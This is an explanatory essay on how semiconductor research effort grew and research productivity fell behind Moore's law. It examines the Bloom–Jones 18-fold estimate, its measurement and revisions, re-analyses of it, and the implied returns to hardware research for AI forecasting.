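# Growth of semiconductor research effort and the returns to hardware research

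## Research effort and research productivity behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that the research effort behind this doubling rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the doubling did not speed up, a unit of research effort produced about one eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. That is a fall of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving roughly every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*, and it is now one of the best-known examples of a field where steady progress takes more and more research effort.

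Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Economists also call this the number of effective researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by research effort. Growth is therefore the product of the two, and it can hold steady for decades while effort rises and productivity falls.

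AI forecasters care about the figure because AI systems might come to do chip research, and the growth of computing power would then depend partly on how much hardware improves with extra research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists better hardware as one way AI could speed up its own development, and diminishing returns to research as one friction that could stop the speedup.

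Bloom and colleagues give the pace of Moore's law as 35 percent a year. This is a continuous rate, meaning the logarithm of the transistor count rises by about 0.35 a year, which is ln 2 / 2 for a doubling every two years. Compounded annually, the same growth is about 41 percent a year. At 35 percent compounded annually, doubling would take about 2.3 years.

Bloom and colleagues measured the output of chip research as a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year. They assumed this rate from a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart going back to 1971, rather than calculating growth for each year. The 18-fold fall in research productivity is therefore the inverse of the 18-fold rise in research effort. If Moore's law slowed towards the end of the period, productivity fell by more than that.

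A more awkward problem is that chip research has other aims besides density, such as saving energy, and work on those aims counts as effort but not as output. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calculates that for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. A fall that large is hard to believe, but a smaller shift is quite possible and would change the estimate. If half of the effort had moved to other goals by 2014, the fall in productivity would be ninefold.

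### The assumption of constant productivity

An idea production function is an equation that gives the growth of a technology as a function of the research effort that goes into it and, in fuller versions, of the level already reached. The simplest one has a single parameter:

growth rate = α × number of researchers

Here α is research productivity, the growth per researcher. If α is constant, a team of fixed size can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and a team twice as large can make it grow twice as fast.

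Constant percentage growth from a fixed number of researchers is a strong assumption, because it requires each researcher to add more in absolute terms every year, exactly in proportion to what earlier researchers have already built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this case as a knife-edge. If a 1 percent higher level of technology makes the flow of improvements more than 1 percent larger, growth accelerates even with a fixed research team. If the flow rises by less than 1 percent, growth fades unless the team expands. The paper places semiconductors well inside the second case, based on evidence from Bloom and colleagues.

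Economists assumed that research productivity, α, was constant partly for historical reasons. The essay *Draft for comment*, written for the website Roots of Progress, explains this history for readers outside economics. In the 1950s Robert Solow showed that lasting growth in output per worker must come from better technology, but he took the rate at which technology improved as given from outside the model. Paul Romer wanted a model in which firms produce technology by paying for research, so he needed a formula linking research to growth. Income per person in the West had grown exponentially for more than a century, and a constant α produces exponential growth from a constant number of researchers. It also keeps the algebra manageable. In the 1990 paper that introduced the model, Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was closer to an assumption than a result.

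The assumption was also attractive for its policy implications. If α is constant, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers permanently raises the economy's growth rate. Bloom and colleagues point out that constant productivity and this policy effect are equivalent, so testing one also tests whether research policy can have such a lasting effect on growth.

In 1995 Charles Jones, who later helped produce the 18-fold estimate, raised an early problem for the assumption that research productivity is constant. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but economic growth had shown no similar increase. Defenders of the assumption reasonably replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and if researchers spread out over more products, the number working on each one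 need not rise. Productivity could then be constant within every product line even though it appeared to fall in national totals.

National statistics cannot settle that dispute, so Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies. Chips were a good place to look for constant productivity because the industry was growing fast and had improved steadily for more than four decades. If α had been constant, an 18-fold rise in effort would have raised the growth rate of density from 35 percent to about 630 percent a year. By 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every six weeks, when in fact it was still doubling every two years.

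Research productivity has also fallen outside semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues find that it fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole. The national figure combines a 23-fold rise in research effort with a decline in growth, whereas the chip figure, with growth held fixed, comes entirely from rising effort. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a short summary for general readers from the American Economic Association, says that growth would fall if research inputs grew more slowly. For chips, maintaining the two-year doubling meant doubling research effort about once a decade.

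### Dividing spending by the skilled wage

Bloom and colleagues had data on research spending, in nominal dollars, from about forty chip firms and equipment makers. They divided each year's total by that year's wage for highly skilled workers, measured as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

Measuring research effort in raw dollars would have been misleading. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers for several decades and keeps a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, while a researcher's annual pay rises from $10,000 to $80,000. The budget rises from $1 million to $8 million, so growth per dollar falls by a factor of eight. But the research has not become harder, because 100 people still achieve the same growth. Dividing the budget by the wage corrects for this, giving 100 researchers at both dates.

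Correcting for inflation would remove only part of the error. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy because better technology makes workers more productive, so a team of constant size costs more over time even in inflation-adjusted dollars. Growth per inflation-adjusted dollar would therefore fall even if the constant-α models were correct, so a fall would not be evidence against them.

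Dividing the research budget by a wage also partly adjusts for differences in talent. A field that expands 18-fold has probably hired its best people first, but a headcount gives every researcher equal weight. Less able recruits earn less, so they add less to the budget and count as less than one full researcher in the measured effort.

This correction divides by the average wage of all male graduates, and many more people go to college now than in 1971. If the average graduate has become less able, that wage has risen more slowly than the wage of a graduate of fixed ability, and the correction overstates the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They got similar results using GDP per person instead of the graduate wage, which suggests that their findings don't depend on that particular wage series, but this check doesn't measure the change in ability.

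Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education spread. They modelled how people choose whether to attend college and whether to work in research or other graduate jobs, then fitted the model to US earnings data, including the earnings of people who moved into or out of research. Applying the estimate to chips is questionable because it covers US research in general and a longer period. Applied in full, it would reduce an 18-fold rise in effort to about ninefold, which would greatly change the size of the result but not its direction. It would also change the forecast, because Ekerdt and Wu expect this source of decline to stop once the share of workers in research stops rising.

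Semiconductor laboratories spend heavily on machines and materials as well as salaries, and the calculation converts all of this spending into a number of effective researchers. An 18-fold rise in that number is therefore not an 18-fold rise in headcount, although writers often describe it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the future of AI, reports that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times more researchers than in the 1970s, and the abstract by Bloom and colleagues has much the same wording. Chan and colleagues note that the input in the original study includes physical capital as well as labour, which makes it a poor guide to what would happen if AI added research labour while the stock of equipment stayed fixed.

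Growth theory justifies dividing research spending by the skilled wage to test whether research productivity is constant, even when much of the money goes on machines. In the models behind this method, research uses part of the economy's general output, so as the economy grows, a budget worth 100 skilled salaries buys better computers and instruments. If research productivity is constant in the relevant sense, those improvements are just enough for 100 effective researchers to sustain the same percentage growth.

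It is less certain that the theory describes actual laboratories. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77 percent of the growth of ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, which have grown much faster than the research workforce. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used US data for 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output, and found that equipment and researchers are poor substitutes for each other. They conclude that research capital has become scarce, and that ideas have not become harder to find. Neither study is about chips, but they raise the possibility that a fall in growth per effective researcher partly reflects a shortage of the right equipment rather than a shrinking stock of good ideas.

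### What "18 times harder" means

Bloom and colleagues write that generating the exponential growth behind Moore's law is around 18 times harder than it was in 1971. The claim concerns percentage growth, while adding one more transistor to a chip has become far easier.

What's New Under the Sun illustrates the difference with cooks who together invent one new recipe a year. That recipe adds 10 percent to a cookbook of 10 recipes, but only 1 percent to a cookbook of 100. The cooks are just as inventive at 100 recipes, but it would take ten times as many of them to keep the cookbook growing by 10 percent a year.

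Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and the number added each year by the same factor. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each effective researcher in 2014 was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971. This was still only one eighteenth of what constant percentage growth per researcher would have required.

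The result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, a convention in growth economics under which a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They call this definition convenient and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

There are still two reasons to prefer percentages. First, if research equipment improves along with everything else, a constant flow of recipes from constant real resources becomes constant percentage growth from a constant number of effective researchers. This argument fits the whole economy better than it fits chips, because chip density grew far faster than wages, which stand in for the rest of the economy. The second reason, also from What's New Under the Sun, is simpler and probably more persuasive here. People are used to computers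 becoming twice as good every few years, and they want to know how much effort it takes to keep that up.

The trend can reverse when ideas are counted in another unit. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted patents at American firms and found that patents per unit of research input have been rising. After allowing for the growth in patents, it found that the firms' growth had declined. This does not contradict the 18-fold figure, which is based on growth rather than patents. Patents don't all represent the same amount of progress, so researchers can produce more of them each year even as doubling the technology takes ever more work.

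## How the 18-fold figure was measured and how far it moves

Bloom and colleagues built their research total from the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Deciding how much of each firm's research related to Moore's law was harder, because company accounts usually give one figure for all research and some firms had other businesses. IBM also developed computers, for example, and AT&T ran a telephone network.

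Bloom and colleagues used patents to divide up the firms' budgets. For each firm, they calculated the share of its US patents that fell in H01L, the international patent class for semiconductors, and smoothed that share over several years. Intel's share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010.

They then totaled the spending in two ways. The narrow measure multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, so it includes only about 8 percent of Intel's 2010 research budget. The broad measure includes all research spending by specialist chip firms such as Intel and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. Dividing each total by the skilled wage gives the number of effective researchers.

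### Results under different counts

The estimated rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 depends heavily on the measure used. Bloom and colleagues hold the growth rate of chip density constant, so research productivity falls by the same factor as research effort rises.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in productivity per year | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
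| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates downweighted | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates downweighted | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel alone (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

The baseline appears to be the broad measure without further adjustment. In the downweighted rows, Bloom and colleagues halved the contribution of the conglomerates, because even their semiconductor patents may cover work unrelated to Moore's law. They also halved the contribution of newer firms, such as Micron, that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars.

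Halving these firms' contribution raises the estimate from 18 to 26, so they must have made up at least about 60% of the 1971 total. To see why, set that total at 1, so that the 2014 total is 18, and let c be the firms' share in 1971. After the halving, the 1971 total is 1 − c/2 and the 2014 total is at most 18. The ratio can reach 26 only if 1 − c/2 is no more than 18/26, which means c is at least about 0.6. The 18-fold figure therefore depends largely on what a few conglomerates spent on chips in 1971, which Bloom and colleagues had to infer from patents.

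The narrow measure has a different weakness, because a firm's share of patents can differ greatly from its share of spending. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post on the same data, puts Intel's research budget at $12 billion in 2015. Eight percent of that is less than $1 billion, which looks low for a company that was developing its own manufacturing processes. The broad measure errs the other way by counting everything Intel spent on circuit design and software. Apart from the uncertainty about 1971, the narrow measure probably understates the rise in effort on transistor density alone, and the broad measure probably overstates it.

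The rows for Intel and AMD are misleading as estimates of research productivity. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's total research. The 347-fold rise in its research mostly reflects a start-up growing into one of the largest chip companies in the world. Crediting Intel with all the growth in chip density in 1971 would make its researchers 250 times as productive as the industry average. AMD was also a small, young company then, so adding it changes almost nothing.

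The 18-fold figure also depends on the choice of wage. In the *Online Appendix* to the published article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two alternatives to the average graduate wage. Adding 1 percent a year to wage growth, as a rough allowance for a fall in the average graduate's ability, reduces the decline in productivity from 6.8 to 5.8 percent a year. Using GDP per person reduces it to 5.6 percent. Over 43 years, these declines compound to about 12-fold and 11-fold, rather than 18-fold.

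The appendix also has a test that doesn't assume a constant rate of progress. It replaces chip density with total factor productivity in US semiconductor manufacturing, which is the growth in output that extra labour, capital and materials cannot explain. With the same two alternative wage series, research productivity fell by 4.6 and 4.4 percent a year between 1975 and 2011. The total decline was roughly fivefold, which is smaller than the decline measured with chip density but still large.

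All these figures are averages over an uneven period. According to Soft Machines, inflation-adjusted research spending in the data grew exponentially until about 2000, levelled off, and began rising again in 2010. Unless real wages fell during those ten years, the number of effective researchers did not grow and, with density growth held constant, research productivity did not fall. One possible reason is that chips introduced after 2000 still benefited from the research boom of the 1990s.

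Soft Machines argues that transistor count is the wrong measure of output because users care about computing power. Microprocessor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, but by only 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2014. The real research spending needed to double performance rose by about 18 percent a year. This makes the decline in research productivity steeper than under transistor count, although the performance data cover general-purpose processors, not the graphics chips used for AI.

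### The revision from 78 to 18

The estimate changed several times before publication. On 4 January 2017, *Must-Read* (DeLong 2017) quoted an abstract in which the number of researchers had risen more than 25-fold. A draft by Bloom and colleagues with the same date has a baseline estimate of 78-fold. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (Wong 2017), a Stanford press release, still reported the 78-fold figure in June. By September, the estimate was 18-fold.

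The January draft used no patent data. Its baseline, compiled with the economist Unni Pillai, summed research at Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Qualcomm and other chip and equipment firms, plus a fixed 21 percent of Motorola's research and 50 percent of Texas Instruments'. Alternative measures gave estimates from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. The highest came from Intel and AMD together, and the lowest from removing the equipment makers from the baseline, so including them had tripled the estimate. The September table has no row without equipment makers, so their effect on the 18-fold figure is unclear.

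The draft left out IBM and AT&T. Bloom and colleagues listed both among 15 large firms, including Toshiba, NEC, Siemens and Samsung, whose chip research they still hoped to isolate using patents. Pillai had warned that leaving out firms like IBM and AT&T might slightly overstate the growth of research. The revised baseline figure was less than a quarter of the original.

The estimate fell from 78 in the draft to 18 in the September version mainly because the estimate of early research was much larger. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7 percent to 0.4 percent, so if Intel's own 1971 spending was the same in both versions, the total for that year must have grown nearly sevenfold. That alone would have cut the estimate to about 12, so the 2014 total must also have grown, by about half. These calculations are rough because the percentages are rounded. If the September version counted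 only the 75 percent of Intel's research suggested by its patents, the 1971 total grew closer to fivefold, which would still be the main cause of the revision.

The estimate has been stable since then. The published article kept it, and the appendix describes the same narrow and broad measures.

### Missing early research and ideas from other fields

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their result would be misleading if the data understated early research and later became more complete. They tried to limit this bias by including firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild. This bias can be serious, since adding missing firms in the revision cut the original estimate by more than three quarters.

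Some early research is probably still missing. Company accounts leave out work at universities and government laboratories, which overstates the rise if these did a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014. Doubling the 1971 total and leaving 2014 unchanged would reduce the 18-fold rise to ninefold. Eliminating the rise would require a 1971 total 18 times as large, which would mean the data missed about 94 percent of that year's research. An omission on that scale is very unlikely now that the largest conglomerates are in the sample.

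A separate industry total suggests an even steeper rise. Electronic Design's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* gives figures from the market research firm IC Insights in which research spending grew by 14.5 percent a year from 1978 to 2018, or about 225-fold before adjusting for wages. Even if wages had grown by 5 percent a year, research effort would have risen about 32-fold. But the series implies that the whole industry spent only about $290 million on research in 1978, so it may undercount conglomerates, as the January draft did.

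The second caveat concerns ideas that come from other fields, such as an advance in materials science that leads to a better chip. The 18-fold figure understates the decline in the productivity of the industry's own research if the contribution from other fields grew, and overstates it if that contribution shrank. For example, if other fields had contributed half of the progress in 1971 and none in 2014, the productivity of the industry's own research would have fallen ninefold. Bloom and colleagues say outside ideas are not a problem for their analysis, because outside help would make chip researchers look more productive and they still find a decline, but this reply does not address the possibility that outside help shrank.

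In a footnote to the January draft, Bloom and colleagues concede this point and say they knew of no evidence that outside help had been larger at the start. This remains possible, but only an extreme change could explain most of an 18-fold decline.

### Ricón's re-analysis

The writer José Luis Ricón reworked the data in 2020 on his website, Nintil. His main doubt was about adding together companies as different as chip designers, foundries that manufacture other companies' designs, and makers of chip-manufacturing tools. He asked whether Broadcom, a designer of communications chips, had ever produced a chip that appeared on the Moore's law chart. He also found that Intel spent far more than any other firm in the data, and wondered whether ideas had become harder to find or Intel had become worse at finding them.

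Ricón compared Intel with its rival AMD. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending grew 6.7-fold, before any adjustment for wages, while AMD's grew 2.4-fold. By 2020, when Ricón was writing, AMD relied on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make its chips, so he added TSMC's research spending to AMD's, and the toolmakers' research spending to both companies'. Intel's spending still pulled ahead. Yet from 2016 to 2020, according to Ricón, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a standard benchmark, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast.

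This comparison is weak evidence about the difficulty of research at the frontier. AMD started far behind and could learn from what Intel had already done, as Ricón acknowledges. The spending figures also stop in 2015, just before the gains in performance, so they miss any later increase in AMD's research. The comparison does suggest that firms differ in how well they use their research budgets, so mismanagement at a company as large as Intel could lower the industry's measured productivity.

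Ricón then narrowed the sample to TSMC and its suppliers, because manufacturers and toolmakers are the firms that fit more transistors onto a chip. This excludes research on power-saving chip designs, but not work on manufacturing processes that reduce power use. The group's spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after he divided by the graduate wage. Correcting for inflation instead gives a similar result. Ricón concluded that productivity still declined and that no plausible selection of firms would show it to be constant.

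He compares his figure with the 8-fold rise in the narrow measure, but that rise took 43 years, while effort at TSMC and its suppliers rose 8-fold in 20. Their effort grew about 10.5 percent a year, faster than the baseline's 6.8 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from TSMC's small size at the start. It was only eight years old in 1995, so the calculation has a milder version of the problem with counting Intel alone from 1971.

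Ricón also understates the gain in density over those 20 years. He calculates a 404-fold gain by compounding 35 percent once a year, but doubling every two years gives 1,024-fold. The error does not affect his estimate of research effort, and correcting it does not change the decline in productivity as long as density grew at a constant rate.

Ricón accepts the calculation but doubts that it shows anything wrong with science. Steady progress from exponentially growing inputs may be how research has always worked, in which case models based on constant productivity are wrong.

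### Research spending since 2014

Nobody appears to have extended the series beyond 2014 with the same firms and patent weights. The files that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) released as *Data and Code* were last changed in October 2019. *From AGI to ASI* still used the 18-fold figure in June 2026.

Other data show that worldwide semiconductor research spending has continued to rise, though unevenly. According to the IC Insights figures in Electronic Design, it grew by 1 percent in 2015 and 2016, 6 percent in 2017 and 7 percent in 2018, when it reached $64.6 billion. Skilled wages probably rose by more than 1 percent in 2015 and 2016, so research effort may have fallen briefly. The IC Insights announcement carried by MCADCafe (2019) describes a longer slowdown in spending growth since the 1980s.

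The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) puts US semiconductor research spending at $70.0 billion in 2024, after average growth of about 7.5 percent a year since 2001. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) gives a record $76.8 billion for 2025. Spending rose almost 10 percent that year while the same companies' sales rose by about a third, so the AI boom has not yet raised research spending in proportion to revenue.

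These totals are not adjusted for wages. In the wage data Ricón used, graduate pay grew by about 3.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2015. If pay kept growing at that rate, the research effort of US chip firms has risen by about 4 percent a year since 2001, slower than the 6.8 percent in the baseline. The comparison is rough, because the US total leaves out TSMC, Samsung and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and it includes all kinds of chip research.

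*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, lists research spending by individual companies in 2022. Intel spent $17.5 billion, TSMC $5.5 billion, Nvidia $5.3 billion, AMD $5 billion and ASML $3.4 billion. To estimate a world total, *GATE* assumes that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with the second-largest spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum is about $90 billion, which *GATE* rounds up to $100 billion. The range around that estimate, from a tenth of it to ten times as much, is too wide to show how much research effort has grown since 2014.

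Extending the original series would also require new decisions about what to count. Nvidia designs AI chips, which TSMC manufactures, and writes software for them. If Nvidia were classified as a specialist chip firm, the broad measure would include all of its research, while the narrow measure would include only the share suggested by its semiconductor patents. The gap between the two measures will probably widen as spending on chip design grows.

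## From rising effort to an estimate of returns

The 18-fold rise in effort shows that chip research became less productive. A forecaster needs to know something else, namely how much progress extra research would bring. To estimate this, economists add two parameters to the simple idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. β (beta) measures how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort by about 13 percent. λ (lambda) measures how progress at a given moment scales with effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises growth by only 41 percent, as might happen if teams duplicate each other's work.

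Research productivity is constant in the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1. The general equation goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods from Epoch AI, calls it the Jones law of motion.

### The ratio of two growth rates

If a technology grows at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. The growth of S^λ must then exactly offset the decline of A^(−β):

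λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives the returns to research, r:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

Chip density grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by about 6.7 percent, so r is about 5. These growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, because a λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 would have produced the same steady growth as a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.1.

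Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They argue that dividing by wages already gives less weight to less able recruits, that duplication should be milder when a field expands gradually, and that economists don't agree on any other value. They also tried a λ of 0.75, which lowers the estimated decline in chip research productivity from 6.8 to 5.1 percent a year. The implied β shrinks in proportion to λ, so r stays the same.

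The separate values matter when effort jumps. Suppose chip firms doubled their research overnight and then let it grow at the old rate. With λ at 1, density growth would jump from 35 to 70 percent a year. A formula in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) implies that growth would lose half of that increase in about six years. With λ at 0.5, growth would rise only to 49 percent but take about 16 years to lose half of the increase. In both cases density would end up about five doublings above its old path, or roughly ten years of Moore's law.

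There is another way to read r. With λ at 1, multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β and adding up over time gives

A^β = β × θ × cumulative research effort

if the technology started from a negligible level. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore doubles A 1/β times, and 1/β is r when λ is 1. If effort has always grown at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate as well, so the 18-fold rise in annual effort can stand in for the rise in the total.

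That substitution assumes that by 1971 the industry had done about 15 years' worth of research at its 1971 level. If it had done only half as much, cumulative effort grew about 35-fold from 1971 to 2014, and r is 4.2 instead of 5.2.

### Estimates for transistor density

Density doubled 21.5 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings, so density doubled about 5 times for each doubling of effort. The same calculation works for the other counts of research effort.

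| Research counted | Period | Rise in effort | Doublings of effort | Doublings of density | r | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 3.0 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 21.5 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Broad, conglomerates downweighted | 1971–2014 | 26-fold | 4.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| January 2017 draft | 1971–2014 | 78-fold | 6.3 | 21.5 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
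| TSMC and suppliers | 1995–2015 | 8.1-fold | 3.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.30 |

Mistakes in counting firms affect r less than they affect the headline figure, because r depends on the number of doublings. The draft's rise in effort is almost ten times the narrow one, but r is only halved. Every value of r is well above 1, the threshold that matters in models where AI does the research.

Less obviously, r also depends on the unit of progress. If an engineer instead measured how many transistors fit along one edge of a chip of fixed size, that number would grow as the square root of density. The same research would then produce a doubling every four years and an r of about 2.6. An r of 5 therefore means five doublings of transistor density, and a forecaster who cares about a different measure has to convert it.

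### Why productivity fell so fast in chips

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year in chips and 5.3 percent a year in the US economy as a whole. Despite this faster fall, the estimates of β suggest that returns diminish less steeply in chips than in the whole economy. In the summary table of the 2017 paper, chips have the lowest positive β, at 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy, between 2.5 and 7.2 for most crop measures, and between 0.9 and 1.8 for samples of listed companies. One measure of cotton research has a negative β because research productivity rose by that measure.

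Research productivity falls at a rate equal to β times the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is about 0.2 and growth is 35 percent a year, so research productivity falls by 7 percent a year. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 and growth is about 1.5 percent, so it falls by 5 percent. Each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder, but the doublings came quickly because research effort was growing fast.

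Bloom and colleagues attribute the growth in effort to demand. Better chips are useful in so many industries that firms kept paying for them as research productivity fell. If chip research had grown at 4.3 percent a year, the rate for US research in general, its productivity would have fallen by only 4.3 percent a year. Density would then have grown by about 22 percent a year instead of 35 percent.

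The gap between sectors is still very wide, though it partly reflects a difference in units, since doubling transistor density is worth less than doubling the whole economy's productivity. At these values of β, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise chip density about 36-fold and economy-wide productivity by about 23 percent.

### Price-performance instead of transistor count

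AI developers care about price-performance, the computing speed they get per dollar, and transistor density is an imperfect guide to it. Density kept increasing after TSMC introduced its 28-nanometre manufacturing process in 2011, but the journalist Tim Culpan cites an analyst's finding that the price of a logic gate stopped falling with that process and then rose.

Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, released between 2006 and 2021. It estimated that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. This is a continuous growth rate of about 28 percent a year. Dividing that rate by the baseline growth in research effort gives an r of 4.2.

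The estimate of r also depends on which GPUs are counted. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, which gives an r of 5.0, and 2.95 years for the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, which gives an r of 3.5. Epoch AI prefers a doubling time of about 2.5 years, because the faster trend may partly reflect AI laboratories switching to better GPUs.

These calculations compare progress from 2006 to 2021 with research from 1971 to 2014. Matching the periods makes the ratio too sensitive to the assumed growth in pay to be usable. According to IC Insights figures in Electronic Design, chip research spending grew by 3.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2013 and by 3.6 percent a year from 2013 to 2018. If graduate pay kept rising at its earlier rate of about 3.3 percent a year, research effort hardly grew after 2008, and r is above 100. If pay grew by 2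 percent a year, r is about 20.

Neither figure is believable, because the ratio is valid only when effort grows steadily. When effort levels off, chips can keep improving because of the large stock of earlier research. Using cumulative effort gives a more sensible answer. Suppose that by 2008 the industry had accumulated 15 years' worth of research at its 2008 level, and that annual effort then stayed flat. By 2018 the total would have grown by two thirds, or 0.74 doublings, while price-performance doubled about 4.1 times. That gives an r of 5.5, or about 7 if the industry started with 20 years' worth.

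The result also depends on whose research is counted. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, the IC Insights totals cover chip firms and foundries but leave out equipment makers, universities and government laboratories. For price-performance, r would be 2.7 with the 10.5 percent annual growth in effort at TSMC and its suppliers, and 7 with the 4 percent at US chip firms. A range of roughly 3 to 7 seems fair for price-performance, and it is no narrower than the range for density.

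Speed per dollar may be too narrow a measure for AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Neither figure is a price-performance trend, because both include the growing number of chips sold. But the measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, and it grew faster. A measure of progress that included these features could give a higher r.

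### How reliable the ratio is

Erdil and colleagues think dividing one growth rate by another is good enough for rough calculations but could be misleading beyond that. They tested the method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed records of its progress and the testing behind it. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the full series gave 0.83, about a third as much.

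They also estimated r for four software fields for which they had only an average rate of progress over one long period. They started from deliberately vague assumptions and updated them on that single observation. The 90 percent interval was 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a method of solving optimisation problems. The chip estimate also rests on one long-run average, so its uncertainty is probably wider than the spread in the table, which reflects only different choices about which research to count.

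More fundamentally, the data may not show that research caused the progress. When effort and technology both grow exponentially, statistics cannot separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the research and productivity series in Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole US economy. Because of this correlation, the 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on growth.

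The problem is worse for chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant 35 percent growth rate, which leaves no year-to-year variation to analyse. If λ and β were both zero, density would rise by 35 percent a year whatever firms spent, which would fit the assumed series perfectly. The argument against that reading relies on knowledge of the industry, since hardly anyone believes that chips would have kept improving if firms had stopped doing research.

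### Demand, production experience and physical limits

Demand for chips could drive both research and progress, but this does not bias the estimate of r if demand affects progress only through research. In that case, more sales pay for more research, research produces denser chips, and r measures the second step. The estimate is too high if demand also speeds up progress in other ways, or if firms spend more because a new technical opportunity has made progress easier. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort and has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in their case studies and did not find a convincing one.

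Effort may also rise because research gets harder. Bloom and colleagues note that chip firms often treat the next doubling as a target, and firms may spend whatever it takes to reach it. In that case, the ratio still gives the right r, provided that nothing else is making research steadily easier or harder.

A more serious objection is that some of the gains may have come from factories improving with practice rather than from research. If practice accounted for half of the 21.5 doublings, r for research would fall from 5.2 to 2.6, and if it accounted for a quarter, r would fall to 3.9. Practice probably matters more for price than for density, because running the same process for longer reduces defects and costs, while fitting more transistors into the same area usually takes a new process. Chip output and research grew together for decades, so it is impossible to tell from the overall trends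 how much each contributed.

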